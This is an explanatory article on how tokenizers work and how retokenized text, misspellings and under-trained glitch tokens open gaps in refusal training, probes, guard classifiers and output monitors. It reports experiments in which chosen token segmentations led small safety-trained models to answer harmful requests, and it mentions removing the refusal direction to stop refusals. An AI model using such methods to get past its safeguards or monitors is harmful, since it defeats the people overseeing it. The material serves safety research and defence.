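# How tokenizers create gaps in safety training and output monitoring

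## Tokenizers, and the places where safety checks read text

A large language model is a program that computes how probable each possible next token is in a given text. Tokens are units of text, often fragments of words, from a fixed list that may hold a few hundred thousand entries. A separate program, the tokenizer, turns text into tokens before the model processes it and turns the model's output back into text. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, and many also run a second system that checks requests and answers. Most of these safeguards depend on how a tokenizer divides the text. But the same sentence can reach a model as different token sequences, a misspelling can change the sequence completely, and two models can divide the same sentence in different places. As a result, a model may still understand text in forms that its safety training, or the system monitoring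 it, doesn't respond to.

### How text becomes tokens

Each token has a numeric ID. The fast.ai tutorial *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer* (2025) explains that the ID picks out one row of a table, and the numbers in that row enter the network instead of the letters. For the token "hug", the model gets a list of numbers with no direct record that the word has three letters.

Most current tokenizers build their vocabulary, the list of available tokens, by byte-pair encoding (BPE). BPE starts from single characters and repeatedly joins the most frequent adjacent pair. It began in 1994 as a data compression method. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch adapted it to text in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (2015) because translation models at the time had vocabularies of only 30,000 to 50,000 whole words, which left out most names and compounds.

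Hugging Face's lesson *Byte-Pair Encoding tokenization* illustrates the procedure with a toy corpus that contains "hug" 10 times, "pug" 5 times, "pun" 12 times, "bun" 4 times and "hugs" 5 times. Split into letters, the corpus contains the pair u, g 20 times, more than any other pair, so the first merge creates the token "ug". The algorithm then recounts the pairs and merges u and n, now the most frequent pair with 16 occurrences, into "un". In the third round, it merges h and "ug", which occur together 15 times, into "hug". A fourth round would merge p and "un", which occur together 12 times, into "pun", and the developer decides when to stop.

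To encode new text, the tokenizer splits it into characters and applies the merges in the order it learned them. With the first three merges, "hugs" goes from [h, u, g, s] to [h, ug, s] and then to [hug, s]. The same text always gives the same result. Merging only adds tokens, so shorter pieces stay in the vocabulary even after longer ones replace them in the text. Sennrich and colleagues found "safeguar" among their symbols although every occurrence of it had become part of "safeguard". Such leftovers can become under-trained tokens, which appear rarely or never in a model's training.

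WordPiece, the method behind Google's BERT family of models, also starts from characters and merges pairs, but it ranks the pairs differently. In the usual account, a pair's score is its frequency divided by the product of the frequencies of its two parts, which favours parts that seldom appear apart. In the toy corpus, u occurs 36 times, g occurs 20 times, and the pair u, g occurs 20 times, so the pair scores 20/(36 × 20), or 1/36. The pair g, s occurs only 5 times, but s also occurs only 5 times, so the pair scores 5/(20 × 5), or 1/20, and WordPiece merges it first.

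WordPiece also encodes differently. It keeps no list of merges and simply takes the longest token that matches the start of the word, then the longest that matches the start of what remains. Hugging Face's *WordPiece tokenization* works through a case where this matters. After merges that produce "gs", "hu" and "hug", longest-match encoding divides "hugs" into [hug, s], while replaying the merges in order would give [hu, gs]. The vocabulary and the word are identical and the tokens differ. (Google never released its training code, and the name covers several procedures. Yavuz, Meister and Pimentel (2026), in *Objective vs. Search*, note that the widely used Hugging Face implementation in fact picks merges by frequency, as BPE does.)

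Unigram, described in *Subword Regularization* (Kudo, 2018), starts with a vocabulary much larger than the target and estimates a probability for each token. It then works out how much worse the vocabulary would fit the corpus without each token, discards the least useful fifth or so, and repeats. Single characters always stay. In the toy corpus, "pu" can be dropped because "pug" and "pun" can still be encoded as [p, ug] and [p, un], whereas three of the five words rely on "ug". To encode a word, Unigram multiplies the probabilities of the tokens in each possible split and picks the split with the highest product. Suppose "hug" had probability 0.05, "ug" 0.08, "h" 0.06 and "s" 0.02. Then [hug, s] would score 0.001 and [h, ug, s] about 0.0001, so the tokenizer would output [hug, s].

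All three methods need a starting alphabet, and an alphabet of characters leaves some out. The toy corpus contains no m, so a tokenizer built on it could only replace the first letter of "mug" with a marker for "unknown". Byte-level BPE avoids this problem by starting from bytes, the 256 values in which computers store text. The standard encoding, UTF-8, represents each character as one to four bytes, so 256 byte tokens are enough to write any text. The 50,257 tokens of OpenAI's GPT-2 were those 256, 50,000 merges and one end-of-text marker. Vocabularies have since grown. In *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026) count 248,077 tokens in use in Alibaba's Qwen3.8, including the same 256 byte tokens. Where a vocabulary covers a script poorly, the tokenizer splits words into many bytes, which raises that language's fragmentation rate, the average number of tokens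 per word.

The byte tokens matter for safety because they guarantee another way to encode a word. A common word may have its own token, but the vocabulary also contains the tokens needed to write it one byte at a time.

### One text, many token sequences

A tokenizer consists of a vocabulary V, an encoder τ and a decoder κ. The encoder maps a text x to a token sequence τ(x), and the decoder joins the pieces of any token sequence into text. Encoding a text and then decoding it returns the original text if the tokenizer does not normalize the text first. Decoding a token sequence and then encoding the result may produce different tokens, because the decoder accepts sequences that the encoder would never produce.

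Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026), in *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*, write the set of all token sequences that spell x as

T(x) = {(t₁, …, tₖ) : every tᵢ is in V, and t₁t₂…tₖ = x}.

One member of this set, τ(x), is the canonical tokenization, and the rest are non-canonical. *Adversarial Tokenization* (Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck, 2025) gives the example of "penguin". Meta's Llama 3 tokenizer splits it into [p, enguin], but "peng" and "uin" are also in the vocabulary, so [peng, uin] is an equally valid tokenization of the word. Replacing one sequence with the other is called retokenization, and it leaves every byte of the text unchanged.

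Wolf and colleagues measure how far a tokenization is from the canonical one by its depth, the number of extra tokens it uses. The canonical tokenization of "penguin" is [p, enguin], and spelling the word letter by letter takes seven tokens, so that spelling has a depth of 5. Depth is a rough measure, because [peng, uin] also has two tokens and therefore a depth of 0, even though it shares no token with the canonical form.

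A word of n characters can be divided into tokens in at most 2ⁿ⁻¹ ways, because each of the n − 1 gaps between neighbouring characters either holds a cut or does not. The limit is 64 for "penguin" and 4 for "dog". A word reaches it only if every fragment of the word is a token. *Tokenisation via Convex Relaxations* (2026) uses the vocabulary {d, o, g, do, og}, under which "dog" has three segmentations, [do, g], [d, og] and [d, o, g]. The fourth division, which leaves the word whole, is unavailable because "dog" is not in the vocabulary. With a byte-level vocabulary, n counts bytes. "Café" has four characters but five bytes, because é takes two, so it has up to 16 segmentations, some of which split the é.

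An exact count does not require listing every sequence. Let N(j) be the number of ways to split the first j characters into tokens, with N(0) = 1. Then N(j) is the sum of N(i) over every earlier position i for which the characters between i and j form a token. For "dog" this gives N(1) = 1, N(2) = 2 and N(3) = 2 + 1 = 3.

The numbers of possible segmentations for separate words multiply, so ten words with 64 segmentations each can be segmented in 2⁶⁰ ways, or about 10¹⁸. In *Where is the signal in tokenization space?*, Geh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) calculated that the paper's abstract has more than 10²⁶⁷ tokenizations under Llama 2's vocabulary. No training set could cover more than a tiny fraction of them.

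### Why training shows the model only one

Developers choose the tokenizer before they train the model because the model's shape depends on it. The input table has one row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary, and the model outputs one score for each. Training adjusts each row to suit its token, so switching to a different tokenizer afterwards would attach the learned numbers to the wrong pieces of text.

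Once the tokenizer is fixed, the developer encodes the training data. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text, and in supervised fine-tuning it learns from example conversations how to answer a user. Both stages normally use the canonical encoder. BPE also doesn't merge across spaces, so a given word between spaces always becomes the same tokens, as Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Broken Tokens?*. The word "penguin" can therefore appear a million times in the training data without ever being encoded as [peng, uin].

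Token IDs don't show that two segmentations spell the same text. In a table by Kudo, "Hello World" is 13586, 137, 255 when cut after "Hell" and 320, 7363, 255 when cut after "H". The network receives these as two different inputs that share only their last ID. Kudo proposed training on randomly varied segmentations so that a model would learn the connection. Some later models have used variants of this method, but it is not standard practice. Reinforcement learning can also expose a model to non-canonical sequences, though to a lesser extent, because the model trains on text it generated itself.

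As a result, models strongly but imperfectly favor canonical sequences. *Decoding-Free Sampling Strategies for LLM Marginalization* (2025) reports that the canonical tokenization generally holds most of the probability that a model assigns to a text. Geh, Zhang and colleagues found exceptions. For "tongueless", Google's Gemma gave the canonical tokenization a probability of 0.474 and the non-canonical [tongue, less] 0.518. The training data could not have taught Gemma that division directly, but it did contain "tongue" and "less" as tokens in other contexts. Wolf and colleagues suggest that such exposure to word fragments lets models interpret segmentations they have never seen.

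### Refusal training, probes, guards and monitors

The first safeguard is within the policy model, the model that answers the user. In refusal training, developers fine-tune this model on harmful requests paired with refusals and harmless requests paired with helpful answers. This shifts the model's weights so that a refusal becomes the likely continuation of certain inputs, but it doesn't produce a list of forbidden topics that anyone could inspect. The canonical encoder tokenizes the requests in the training set, as it does all other data.

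Researchers have located part of the mechanism. As a model processes a prompt, it computes at every layer and for every token a list of thousands of numbers, the activations, which one can treat as a point in a space of many dimensions. To find a refusal direction, one averages the activations for a set of harmful prompts, does the same for harmless prompts, and subtracts the second average from the first. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, used 32 prompts of each kind and read the activations at a fixed position close to where the model's reply begins. If r is the resulting direction, scaled to length 1, and h the activations, then

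h′ = h + αr

pushes the model towards refusal with strength α, and

h′ = h − (h · r)r

removes whatever part of h points along r.

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) applied both operations to a range of chat models. Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions. Removing the direction at every layer and token reduced refusals and led the models to produce unsafe answers, while adding it made them refuse harmless requests. The direction is useful for controlling refusal, but the "single" in the title now looks too simple. Joad and colleagues computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal, from hate speech to questions too incomplete to answer, and found many of them far apart, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle). Yet adding any of the 11 had much the same effect, making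 the model refuse more requests of every kind, including harmless ones. Removing the safety direction left refusal rates of roughly 0.3 to 0.5 on several kinds of request unrelated to safety.

A probe measures the same activations without changing them. It is a simple classifier, often just a weighted sum w · h + b with a threshold, that a researcher fits to the activations of labelled prompts, so the labels determine what it detects. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, reviews evidence that harmfulness and refusal have separate directions, the first measurable at the user's instruction and the second just after it. Activations can therefore still mark a request as harmful when an attack has suppressed the refusal, and a probe for harmfulness could flag a request that a probe for refusal would miss.

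A guard classifier is a separate model that labels prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. Developers place it before the policy model, after it, or both. Joad and colleagues used one, WildGuard, to sort their models' replies into refusals and compliant answers. "Monitor" is the broadest of these terms and covers any system that checks a policy model's output or internal state for unwanted behaviour. It could be a guard classifier on the output, a probe that runs during generation, or a language model that reads stored transcripts.

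### What each check reads

These safeguards sit at different points between the user's text and the model's reply, and what reaches them differs.

| Check | What it reads | Effect of changing the policy's tokens but not the text |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword filter, or a person reading a log | The text | None |
| Refusal training | The policy's token IDs | The input changes |
| Monitor that receives the policy's own tokens | The policy's token IDs | The input changes |
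| Guard classifier, or a model reading transcripts | Its own re-encoding of the text | None |
| Probe | The policy's activations | The input changes, because activations depend on the tokens |

When the policy model processes a token sequence t, the system decodes t to text and a guard with encoder τ_g encodes that text afresh, so the guard processes τ_g(κ(t)). Every sequence in T(x) decodes to the same x, so retokenizing the policy's input cannot change the guard's input. It also means the guard cannot detect that the policy received an unusual sequence. A similar mismatch can affect the policy's output. If a policy model writes "keyboard" as [key, board], and its vocabulary also contains "keyboard" as one token, a transcript reader with the same tokenizer will process one token where the policy produced two. A probe run on the re-encoded transcript will then measure activations that did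 not occur when the policy generated the text.

A misspelling changes the text itself, x, so it affects every row of the table, though not equally. A keyword filter misses the altered word. The policy and the guard each tokenize the new string by their own rules, as the two encoders did with "hugs", so one may keep a recognizable fragment that the other splits.

The gaps in the table also differ in who can exploit them. A commercial chat service accepts text and runs the tokenizer itself, so an outside user cannot choose the segmentation. Anyone who runs a model with downloadable weights can feed it any token sequence. In both cases, anyone who can enter text can misspell a word or write in another language.

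### The condition for a blind spot

None of these differences is dangerous by itself. A blind spot arises when the policy model understands a harmful input but the safeguard that should respond to it does not. If H is the set of harmful inputs, U the set the policy understands, and R the set the safeguard responds to, the blind spot is the part of H that lies inside U and outside R. For a monitor, the same definition applies to the policy's outputs. For refusal, Wolf and colleagues use an older term, "mismatched generalization", which means that a model's abilities extend to altered inputs but its safety training does not.

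A missing refusal does little harm if an odd segmentation scrambles the request so badly that the model replies with nonsense, so understanding has to be shown separately. Zheng and colleagues tested it on ordinary tasks, giving three instruction-tuned models 20 benchmarks with randomly retokenized prompts. Qwen-2.5-7B kept 93.4% of its normal performance and OLMo-2-7B kept 73.1%. With prompts spelled out character by character, the figures were 90.8% and 62.0%. These are small models from 2024, tested mostly on English, and *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) found that the tolerance varies widely between languages. Still, the models clearly understand token sequences well beyond those seen in training.

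R has to be measured separately, and for refusal it does not extend as far. In *Adversarial Tokenization*, Geh and colleagues got three safety-trained models to answer harmful requests by changing only the segmentation. Wolf and colleagues examined models' internals under the same attack and found that the signal to refuse weakened, while information about the request's topic largely survived. A probe for refusal lost accuracy, but a probe for topic lost no more than it did under random retokenization of equal depth.

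A blind spot depends on both sets, so it can grow even if the safeguard doesn't change. In Zheng and colleagues' comparison, the stronger models were also more tolerant of strange segmentations. If a developer replaces a policy model with a more capable one but keeps the old guard classifier, U may expand to include disguised or broken text that the previous model could not follow, while R stays the same.

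## The same text divided into different tokens

Retokenization changes the token boundaries but not the text, so it isolates the effect of the boundaries. A paraphrase or misspelling changes both, so either could explain a different answer. Geh and colleagues were the first to show that a new segmentation alone can lead safety-trained models to answer harmful requests. Researchers have since examined the internals of models given such input to find out why they can read segmentations absent from their training and why they don't always refuse harmful requests segmented this way.

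### How a model reassembles a split word

Even in ordinary text, models have to build words from pieces. Llama 3 receives "penguin" as [p, enguin], and neither piece has much to do with birds, so the model must combine them before it can use the word. Each layer can help combine the pieces. Attention brings information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward block then processes the activations at each token separately.

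*From Tokens to Words* (2024) found that in the first two layers, the last piece of a multi-token word attended more to the tokens just before it than a single-token word did. In later layers it attended less, which suggests that the model gathers the pieces early. The same reassembly occurred when the experimenters split a single-token word into pieces. According to *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026), attention writes a signal from the earlier pieces into the last position, and the feed-forward block combines that signal with the last piece's own representation. A model that has learned to do this for [p, enguin] already has most of the mechanism it needs for [peng, uin].

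In *From Tokens to Words*, 23% of multi-token words never became readable from the activations at their last piece. *Word Factory* tested only words that normally have a single token, because it judged success against the activations for the whole word. It is still unknown whether rare words and technical terms follow the same two steps.

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, studied the extreme case, text that reaches the model one character at a time. At each layer they compared the activations at every character with the rows of the model's input table and noted the five tokens that matched best. If T is the set of different canonical tokens in the text, and P is the set of all tokens noted at that layer, the recovery score is

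R = |T ∩ P| / |T|.

The word "gas", entered as [g, a, s], counts as recovered if the token "gas" appears among the matches. On four question-answering benchmarks, the best layer of Google's Gemma-2-9B recovered about 96% of the tokens. Llama-3.2-3B recovered 56% to 71% and Qwen2.5-7B 51% to 55%.

A high score shows that the word is present in the activations, but the model might not use it, so Yang and colleagues tested what happens when the word is removed. They subtracted the part of the activations that points along w, the vector the model associates with a token, much as other researchers remove a refusal direction. Accuracy dropped sharply when they began in the early layers and barely changed when they began in later ones, although a late start also alters fewer layers. In Llama, only about a quarter of the tokens were recoverable in the early layers, yet removing those caused most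 of the drop in accuracy. In a second experiment, they blocked attention among the characters of the same token. Blocking it in the first five layers lowered the recovery score, and accuracy fell far more when the blocking started early than when it started late.

Recovery is clearly part of the explanation, but the recovery score is a poor predictor of which model loses the least accuracy. Qwen recovered about half the tokens on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and lost only 2.3 percentage points of accuracy when the questions were split into characters. Llama recovered 70% and lost 35.8 points. The pattern is more consistent within a model family. The Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters lost 24.5, 6.7 and 2.3 points, respectively, and the larger ones recovered more words in their early layers. Qwen recovered 86% of two-character tokens but only 39% of those with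 five or more characters. The results, all for English, looked similar when words were split at random instead of into characters.

### When the ability appears in training

Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, followed the ability through the training of OLMo-2-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They gave successive versions of the model the same programming prompts in canonical and non-canonical form and recorded the activations at the last token of each prompt. The displacement is the difference between the two,

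x = h(non-canonical) − h(canonical).

During pretraining, both the average displacement and its spread shrank in every layer except the last, where the average grew. The last layer differs from the one before it only by a normalization step, so the growth there may partly reflect a change of scale. The displacement did not vanish in any layer, so the model learned to represent different segmentations similarly but not identically.

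A second experiment tested whether the model could recognize a text in another segmentation. It measured surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the next token, in nats. Without any context, the Wikipedia passages in the test averaged about 2.5 nats per token, which corresponds to a probability of 8%. When a retokenized copy of the passage came first, surprisal fell to about 0.06 nats, or a probability of 94%. The prompt stated that the two texts were identical, so the test measures how well the model can match them, which doesn't require understanding. But this ability also grew during pretraining, and kept improving after the model's predictions without a copy had levelled off.

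Zheng and colleagues found that models answered questions in character tokens fluently only after instruction tuning. The pretrained-only versions of the same models gave replies that were close to gibberish ("I aam glade tio hear"), though some were recognizably on topic. They could still read the questions. When asked to repeat a single retokenized word, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B was right 90.8% of the time and the instruction-tuned version 92.0%. Neither version could tell a retokenized word from a misspelled one. When shown a real misspelling in canonical tokens beside a correctly spelled word in unusual tokens and asked which contained the error, the base version scored 48.2% and the instruction-tuned version 55.8%, where guessing would give 50%.

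Zheng and colleagues conclude that both kinds of model treat retokenized text as misspelled text. A pretrained-only model continues a document in the same style, errors included, while instruction tuning teaches a model to answer fluently however the user writes. Their ablations support this account. After they fine-tuned a small Llama model in the usual way, 79% of the words in its answers to character-level prompts were common English words, compared with 7% after the same fine-tuning without the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's.

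This matters for safety because developers also teach refusal during the fine-tuning that follows pretraining. The habit of answering fluently extends to unusual segmentations, so a model that fails to refuse a harmful request split this way is likely to produce a readable answer. Writing a free-form answer may even help the model cope with the unusual tokens. All three models that Zheng and colleagues tested kept more of their performance when they wrote out an answer than when they picked an option from a list, possibly because their own canonically tokenized text soon became part of the input.

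Models still understand text less well as the tokens get smaller. OLMo-2-7B, the model in which researchers have studied refusal most closely, was the least tolerant of the three. It solved 73.9% of a set of grade-school mathematics problems with canonical tokenization, 50.8% with random retokenization and 38.1% when the text was split into characters. In Jain and colleagues' programming tests, it did better on prompts with typing errors than on correctly spelled prompts in unusual tokens. The two changes were not equal in size, since each typing error altered only one letter of a token, but the result shows that text that looks unchanged to a person can be harder for the model than text with visible errors.

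### The uneven effect of single splits

Benchmark averages don't show which splits matter. Wolf and colleagues measured the effect of the smallest possible change, replacing one canonical token with two. They took the base version of OLMo-2-7B, gave it the start of a sentence as a token sequence t, and calculated how unlikely the model found a fixed continuation y:

f(t) = −log P(y | t).

The function f is the negative log-likelihood of the continuation, again in nats. The effect of a split is the value of f after the split minus its value for the canonical sequence, so a positive number means the split made the continuation harder to predict. They tried all 526 splits that the vocabulary allowed in twenty short sentences.

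Most splits had little effect. The median effect was 0.11 nats, which lowers the probability of the continuation by about a tenth, and 39.2% of the splits made the continuation easier to predict. Splitting "river" into [riv, er] in "The river had carved a deep canyon over" had the largest effect, 4.02 nats, which divides the probability by more than fifty. Among the splits that made prediction harder, the top tenth accounted for a third of the total increase.

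No simple rule identifies the damaging splits. The sentence a split belonged to explained 18% of the variation on its own. Adding seven properties of the split, including the token's frequency and length and the position of the cut, raised that to 21%. Prose from Wikipedia gave much the same results as the constructed sentences, while code was more sensitive, with a median effect of 0.29 nats.

The effect of repeated splitting is also irregular, and the number of splits predicts only part of it. Wolf and colleagues took sixteen of the sentences and split each one step by step, in fifty random orders, until it had twenty extra tokens. Every sentence became less useful for predicting its continuation as the splits accumulated. The harm from each further split grew in nine sentences, shrank in four, and showed no clear trend in three. A rise in harm common to all sentences accounted for 36%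 of the variance, differences between sentences for 43%, and the particular order of splits for 21%.

These measurements describe harmless sentences in a model without safety training, so they can't be assumed to apply to refusals. When Wolf and colleagues repeated them on fine-tuned models, many of the sensitive positions had moved, and most of the change occurred in the first stage of fine-tuning. The uneven pattern does carry over. If a few splits have large effects and most have almost none, someone who can choose among segmentations can do much better than chance.

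### Unsafe answers to unchanged requests

Wolf and colleagues measured refusal in the instruction-tuned OLMo-2-7B using 200 requests from AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful instructions. Llama Guard 3, a guard classifier from Meta, judged the answers. With canonical tokens, no answers were unsafe. With random segmentations that added 21 to 40 tokens, 22.8% of attempts produced an unsafe answer. With segmentations chosen adversarially for each request, the attack success rate was 40.0% when the model always wrote its most probable next token and 45.8% when it sampled tokens at random in the usual way.

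The random result is in some ways more informative, because nearly a quarter of the random segmentations failed without anyone selecting them, whereas an adversarial choice might turn up only rare exceptions in an otherwise sound system. The gap between the two results is also smaller than it looks, because the random figure is a share of attempts and the adversarial figure is a share of requests. The share of requests that fail at least once can only go up with more random attempts per request.

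Adversarial segmentation had a similar effect on two other models, raising the rate of unsafe answers from 0.010 to 0.320 in Llama-3.2-3B and from 0.030 to 0.385 in Gemma-3-4B. All three models are small, and nobody has published comparable figures for the largest models of 2026.

The attack rates depend on who judges the answers. Wolf and colleagues read 56 responses that Llama Guard had labelled unsafe and found that 39 (70%) were harmful. Of the rest, 9 did not address the request, 7 were refusals and 1 was meaningless text. If the same share held for the main results, the attack rates of 0.400 and 0.228 would fall to about 0.28 and 0.16. A second automatic judge, the HarmBench classifier, also gave lower rates than Llama Guard throughout. The correction is approximate because one person labelled the 56 responses, which came from an earlier version of the experiment.

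That earlier version also shows how much the results depend on formatting. It reported a success rate of 0.565 for the adversarial attack, but the test code left out a line break in the chat format and the marker that opens the model's turn. After Wolf and colleagues fixed both errors and reran the attacks, the rate was 0.400. The effect remains after all of these corrections, since the judge found no unsafe answers to the same requests in canonical tokens.

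### What happens to the refusal signal

A model might answer a retokenized request because it no longer recognizes the subject, or because it recognizes the subject but still fails to refuse. To distinguish these explanations, Wolf and colleagues used two probes on OLMo-2-7B's final-layer activations at the last token before the reply. The refusal probe separated harmful prompts from harmless ones, and the topic probe sorted harmful prompts into six subjects, such as fraud and malware. The researchers trained both probes on canonical prompts, then applied them unchanged to 63 held-out harmful prompts. For the random condition, they gave each prompt as many extra tokens as the adversarial segmentation had added.

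| Segmentation | Unsafe answers | Refusal probe, accuracy | Topic probe, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canonical | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.762 |
| Random | 0.228 | 0.603 | 0.571 |
| Adversarial | 0.400 | 0.317 | 0.587 |

(The first column of figures comes from the full set of 200 prompts, and its random segmentations are a separate sample.)

Random retokenization reduced the number of prompts the refusal probe recognized as harmful from all 63 to 38, and the number the topic probe classified correctly from 48 to 36. Adversarial segmentations lowered the refusal probe's count further, to 20, but the topic probe still classified 37 prompts correctly. Always guessing the most common topic would have been right 35% of the time. Unfamiliar token boundaries alone therefore weakened the model's representation of the topic, and choosing them adversarially did further damage almost only to the refusal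 signal.

This selectivity arises because an adversarial segmentation succeeds only if the model produces a usable answer, which requires it to recover the meaning of the request. The successful segmentations are therefore those that weaken refusal while preserving the meaning. The result shows that the refusal signal can weaken while the topic signal remains, but it doesn't show that segmentations in general preserve the topic.

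Wolf and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, choosing segmentations to mislead the topic probe. With these segmentations, the topic probe failed on 36 of the 49 prompts it had classified correctly in canonical form, while the refusal probe still recognized about 57 of the 63 prompts as harmful. This test predates the corrected evaluation, but it makes it harder to argue that the two signals always fail together and that refusal is just the more fragile one.

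Wolf and colleagues measured how far random retokenization moved the activations at the last prompt token, as a squared distance divided by the squared size of the canonical activations. At layer 8 of 32, the distance was 0.41 for harmful prompts and 0.36 for harmless ones. At layer 16, it was 0.66 and 0.32. A refusal signal may normally form between those layers for harmful prompts, and retokenization may prevent it from forming fully, while harmless prompts have no such signal to lose. This interpretation is tentative because the two sets of prompts also differ in other ways. Word recovery might explain the lost refusals if the model recovers words too late or too weakly to trigger a refusal, but neither Yang and colleagues nor Wolf and colleagues measured recovery and refusal on the same prompts.

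The probe results come from one model, and with 63 prompts, each accuracy has a 95% margin of error of about 12 percentage points. The drop from 38 prompts to 20 is too large to attribute to chance, but the true topic scores could differ by several points even though the measured ones are nearly identical.

It is also uncertain whether the refusal signal disappears under attack or moves to another direction in the activations. Wolf and colleagues argue that it disappears, because a newly fitted probe did no better than the frozen one on the original model. But they fitted the new probe on canonical activations as well, which for the original model are the same kind of data used to fit the frozen probe, so the two were bound to agree. Neither probe would detect a signal that had moved, and finding it would require a probe fitted on retokenized prompts.

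The position of the probe matters for a similar reason. Wolf and colleagues probed only the position just after the instruction, where the decision to refuse shows up. A probe for harmfulness at the instruction itself might still have flagged the request.

The canonical prompt also doesn't reveal which requests are at risk. On the original model, Wolf and colleagues tried to predict which prompts an adversarial segmentation would break, scoring each predictor on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The refusal probe's confidence on the canonical prompt scored between 0.507 and 0.532, and measures of how sensitive the prompt was to single splits scored 0.62 to 0.64. The probe's confidence on the attacked segmentation scored 0.85, but it is available only after the attack. These figures also predate the corrected evaluation. A developer who finds that a model firmly refuses canonical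 prompts has learned almost nothing about how its refusals will hold up under retokenization.

### Putting the refusal direction back

A probe can show only that a signal and a behavior change together, so Wolf and colleagues tested for causation by changing the model's activations. They computed a refusal direction from canonical prompts at layer 16. For the 80 adversarial segmentations that had drawn unsafe answers, they added this direction to the activations from the last prompt token onward as the model wrote its reply. They set the strength to the average level found in canonical harmful prompts.

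The model now refused 63 of the 80 requests, a rate of 0.787, and gave unsafe answers to only 4. Adding a random direction of the same length produced no refusals, and 74 of the 80 answers remained unsafe. Restoring refusal therefore depends on the particular direction, not just the size of the change. In the earlier version of the experiment, the refusal rate also rose with the strength of the added direction, from 0.150 at half strength to 0.761 at full strength and 1.000 at double strength.

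Together with the probe results, this supports the explanation that the model fails to refuse prompts made of unusual tokens because too little of the refusal signal reaches the later parts of the network. Those parts can still turn the signal into a refusal. If retokenization had broken that mechanism, restoring the signal would have had little effect.

Steering along this direction at the same strength also made the model refuse 55.0% of harmless prompts. The direction controls refusal in general, so a refusal produced this way does not show that the model has recognized a request as harmful. The experiment also can't rule out that retokenization disturbs other things that contribute to unsafe answers. A stricter test would restore each attacked prompt to the exact level it had along this direction in canonical form, then check that the model still answered retokenized harmless prompts.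 As a defence, constant steering would block far too many useful replies, so Wolf and colleagues used fine-tuning on retokenized prompts as a practical remedy.

### Who can choose the tokens

All of these attacks require control over token IDs. People who run an open-weight model themselves have that control, as do users of APIs that accept token IDs in place of text. Many hosted services accept only text, so the rates of 0.228 and 0.400 don't apply to prompts typed by their users.

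An attacker who can submit token IDs needs little skill. Wolf and colleagues point out that such an attacker doesn't need to see the model's output probabilities, because random segmentations already work on more than a fifth of attempts. Retokenization adds little for people who hold a model's weights, since they have more reliable ways to stop it refusing, such as removing the refusal direction or fine-tuning the model again. It adds more risk when a company hosts an open-weight model for others through an interface that accepts token IDs and relies on the model's own refusals, because users can't alter the weights but can choose the segmentation.

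Restricting users to text doesn't guarantee canonical input either, because models sometimes generate non-canonical tokens and then read them back as context. Users can also misspell words, which may weaken refusal in a similar way if models do mistake retokenized words for misspelled ones, as Zheng and colleagues concluded.

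## Tokens the model has hardly ever seen

Under-trained tokens rarely or never appeared in the model's training data, unlike the tokens in retokenized text, which are familiar but combined in unfamiliar ways. The tokenizer produces an under-trained token whenever the matching string appears in ordinary text, so anyone can send the token by typing that string, even to a service that accepts only text.

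### How a token goes untrained

Developers usually build the tokenizer on a small sample of text and then train the model on a much larger collection, which they have often filtered further. A string that is common in the sample but missing from the collection gets a token that the model never learns to use. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) compares models with and without this mismatch. EleutherAI used the same public dataset for GPT-NeoX 20B and its tokenizer, and only 10 of the model's 993 most suspicious tokens proved to be under-trained. OLMo v1.7 reuses that tokenizer with different training data, and more than 170 of its tokens proved to be under-trained.

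BPE counts occurrences, not documents, so a single file can add tokens to a vocabulary. Land and Bartolo traced several tokens in StarCoder2, a code model, to one file of word-game solutions that included Swiss German dialect words. Other under-trained tokens are fragments left over from merging, like the "safeguar" that Sennrich and colleagues found. Developers also add tokens by hand, sometimes with errors that prevent the tokenizer from ever producing them. Cohere's Command R models had more than 1,400 such emoji tokens, which only someone who controls the token IDs could send.

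### One embedding through training

Suppose a model has separate tables for input and output, and let e be one token's row in the input table. With learning rate η, weight decay λ and gradient g, a simplified training step is

e ← (1 − ηλ)e − ηg.

Weight decay shrinks the numbers in a token's row a little at every step, and the gradient moves them in a useful direction. If the token is absent from a batch of training text, its row plays no part in the model's predictions, so g is zero and the row only shrinks. After T steps, the row of a token that never appears has (1 − ηλ)ᵀ of its starting length. If η is 0.0003 and λ is 0.1, that is about 5% after 100,000 steps and less than a millionth after 500,000. A few appearances would move the row briefly, but decay would then undo most of that movement.

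Without weight decay, an unseen token's embedding row stays at its small random starting values. Land and Bartolo found some models trained with weight decay on these rows and some without. They also found a version in GPT-NeoX that shrinks only the rows in use, which leaves unseen rows short but not near zero. In each case, the network receives a vector it has never learned to interpret.

The output table behaves differently because every row takes part in every prediction. If h is the model's final activation vector and p is the probability it gives to a wrong token, the gradient on that token's output row is p times h, so the training step pushes the row away from h. Because an unseen token is always wrong, all unseen tokens receive similar pushes, and their rows end up pointing in a similar direction that gives them very low scores everywhere. A model often can't repeat such a token because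 the input row carries no useful information about the string and the output row makes the right answer improbable. In models that use one table for both input and output, the unseen rows drift in this shared direction instead of staying where they started.

### SolidGoldMagikarp

The phenomenon became widely known in early 2023 through *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* (Rumbelow and Watkins, 2023). Rumbelow and Watkins had found strings, including " SolidGoldMagikarp" with a leading space, that caused strange behavior in OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3 models. When asked to repeat one of these strings, a model might give a different word, evade the request or insult the user. In *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) recorded one GPT-3 model answering "Distribute" when asked to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp".

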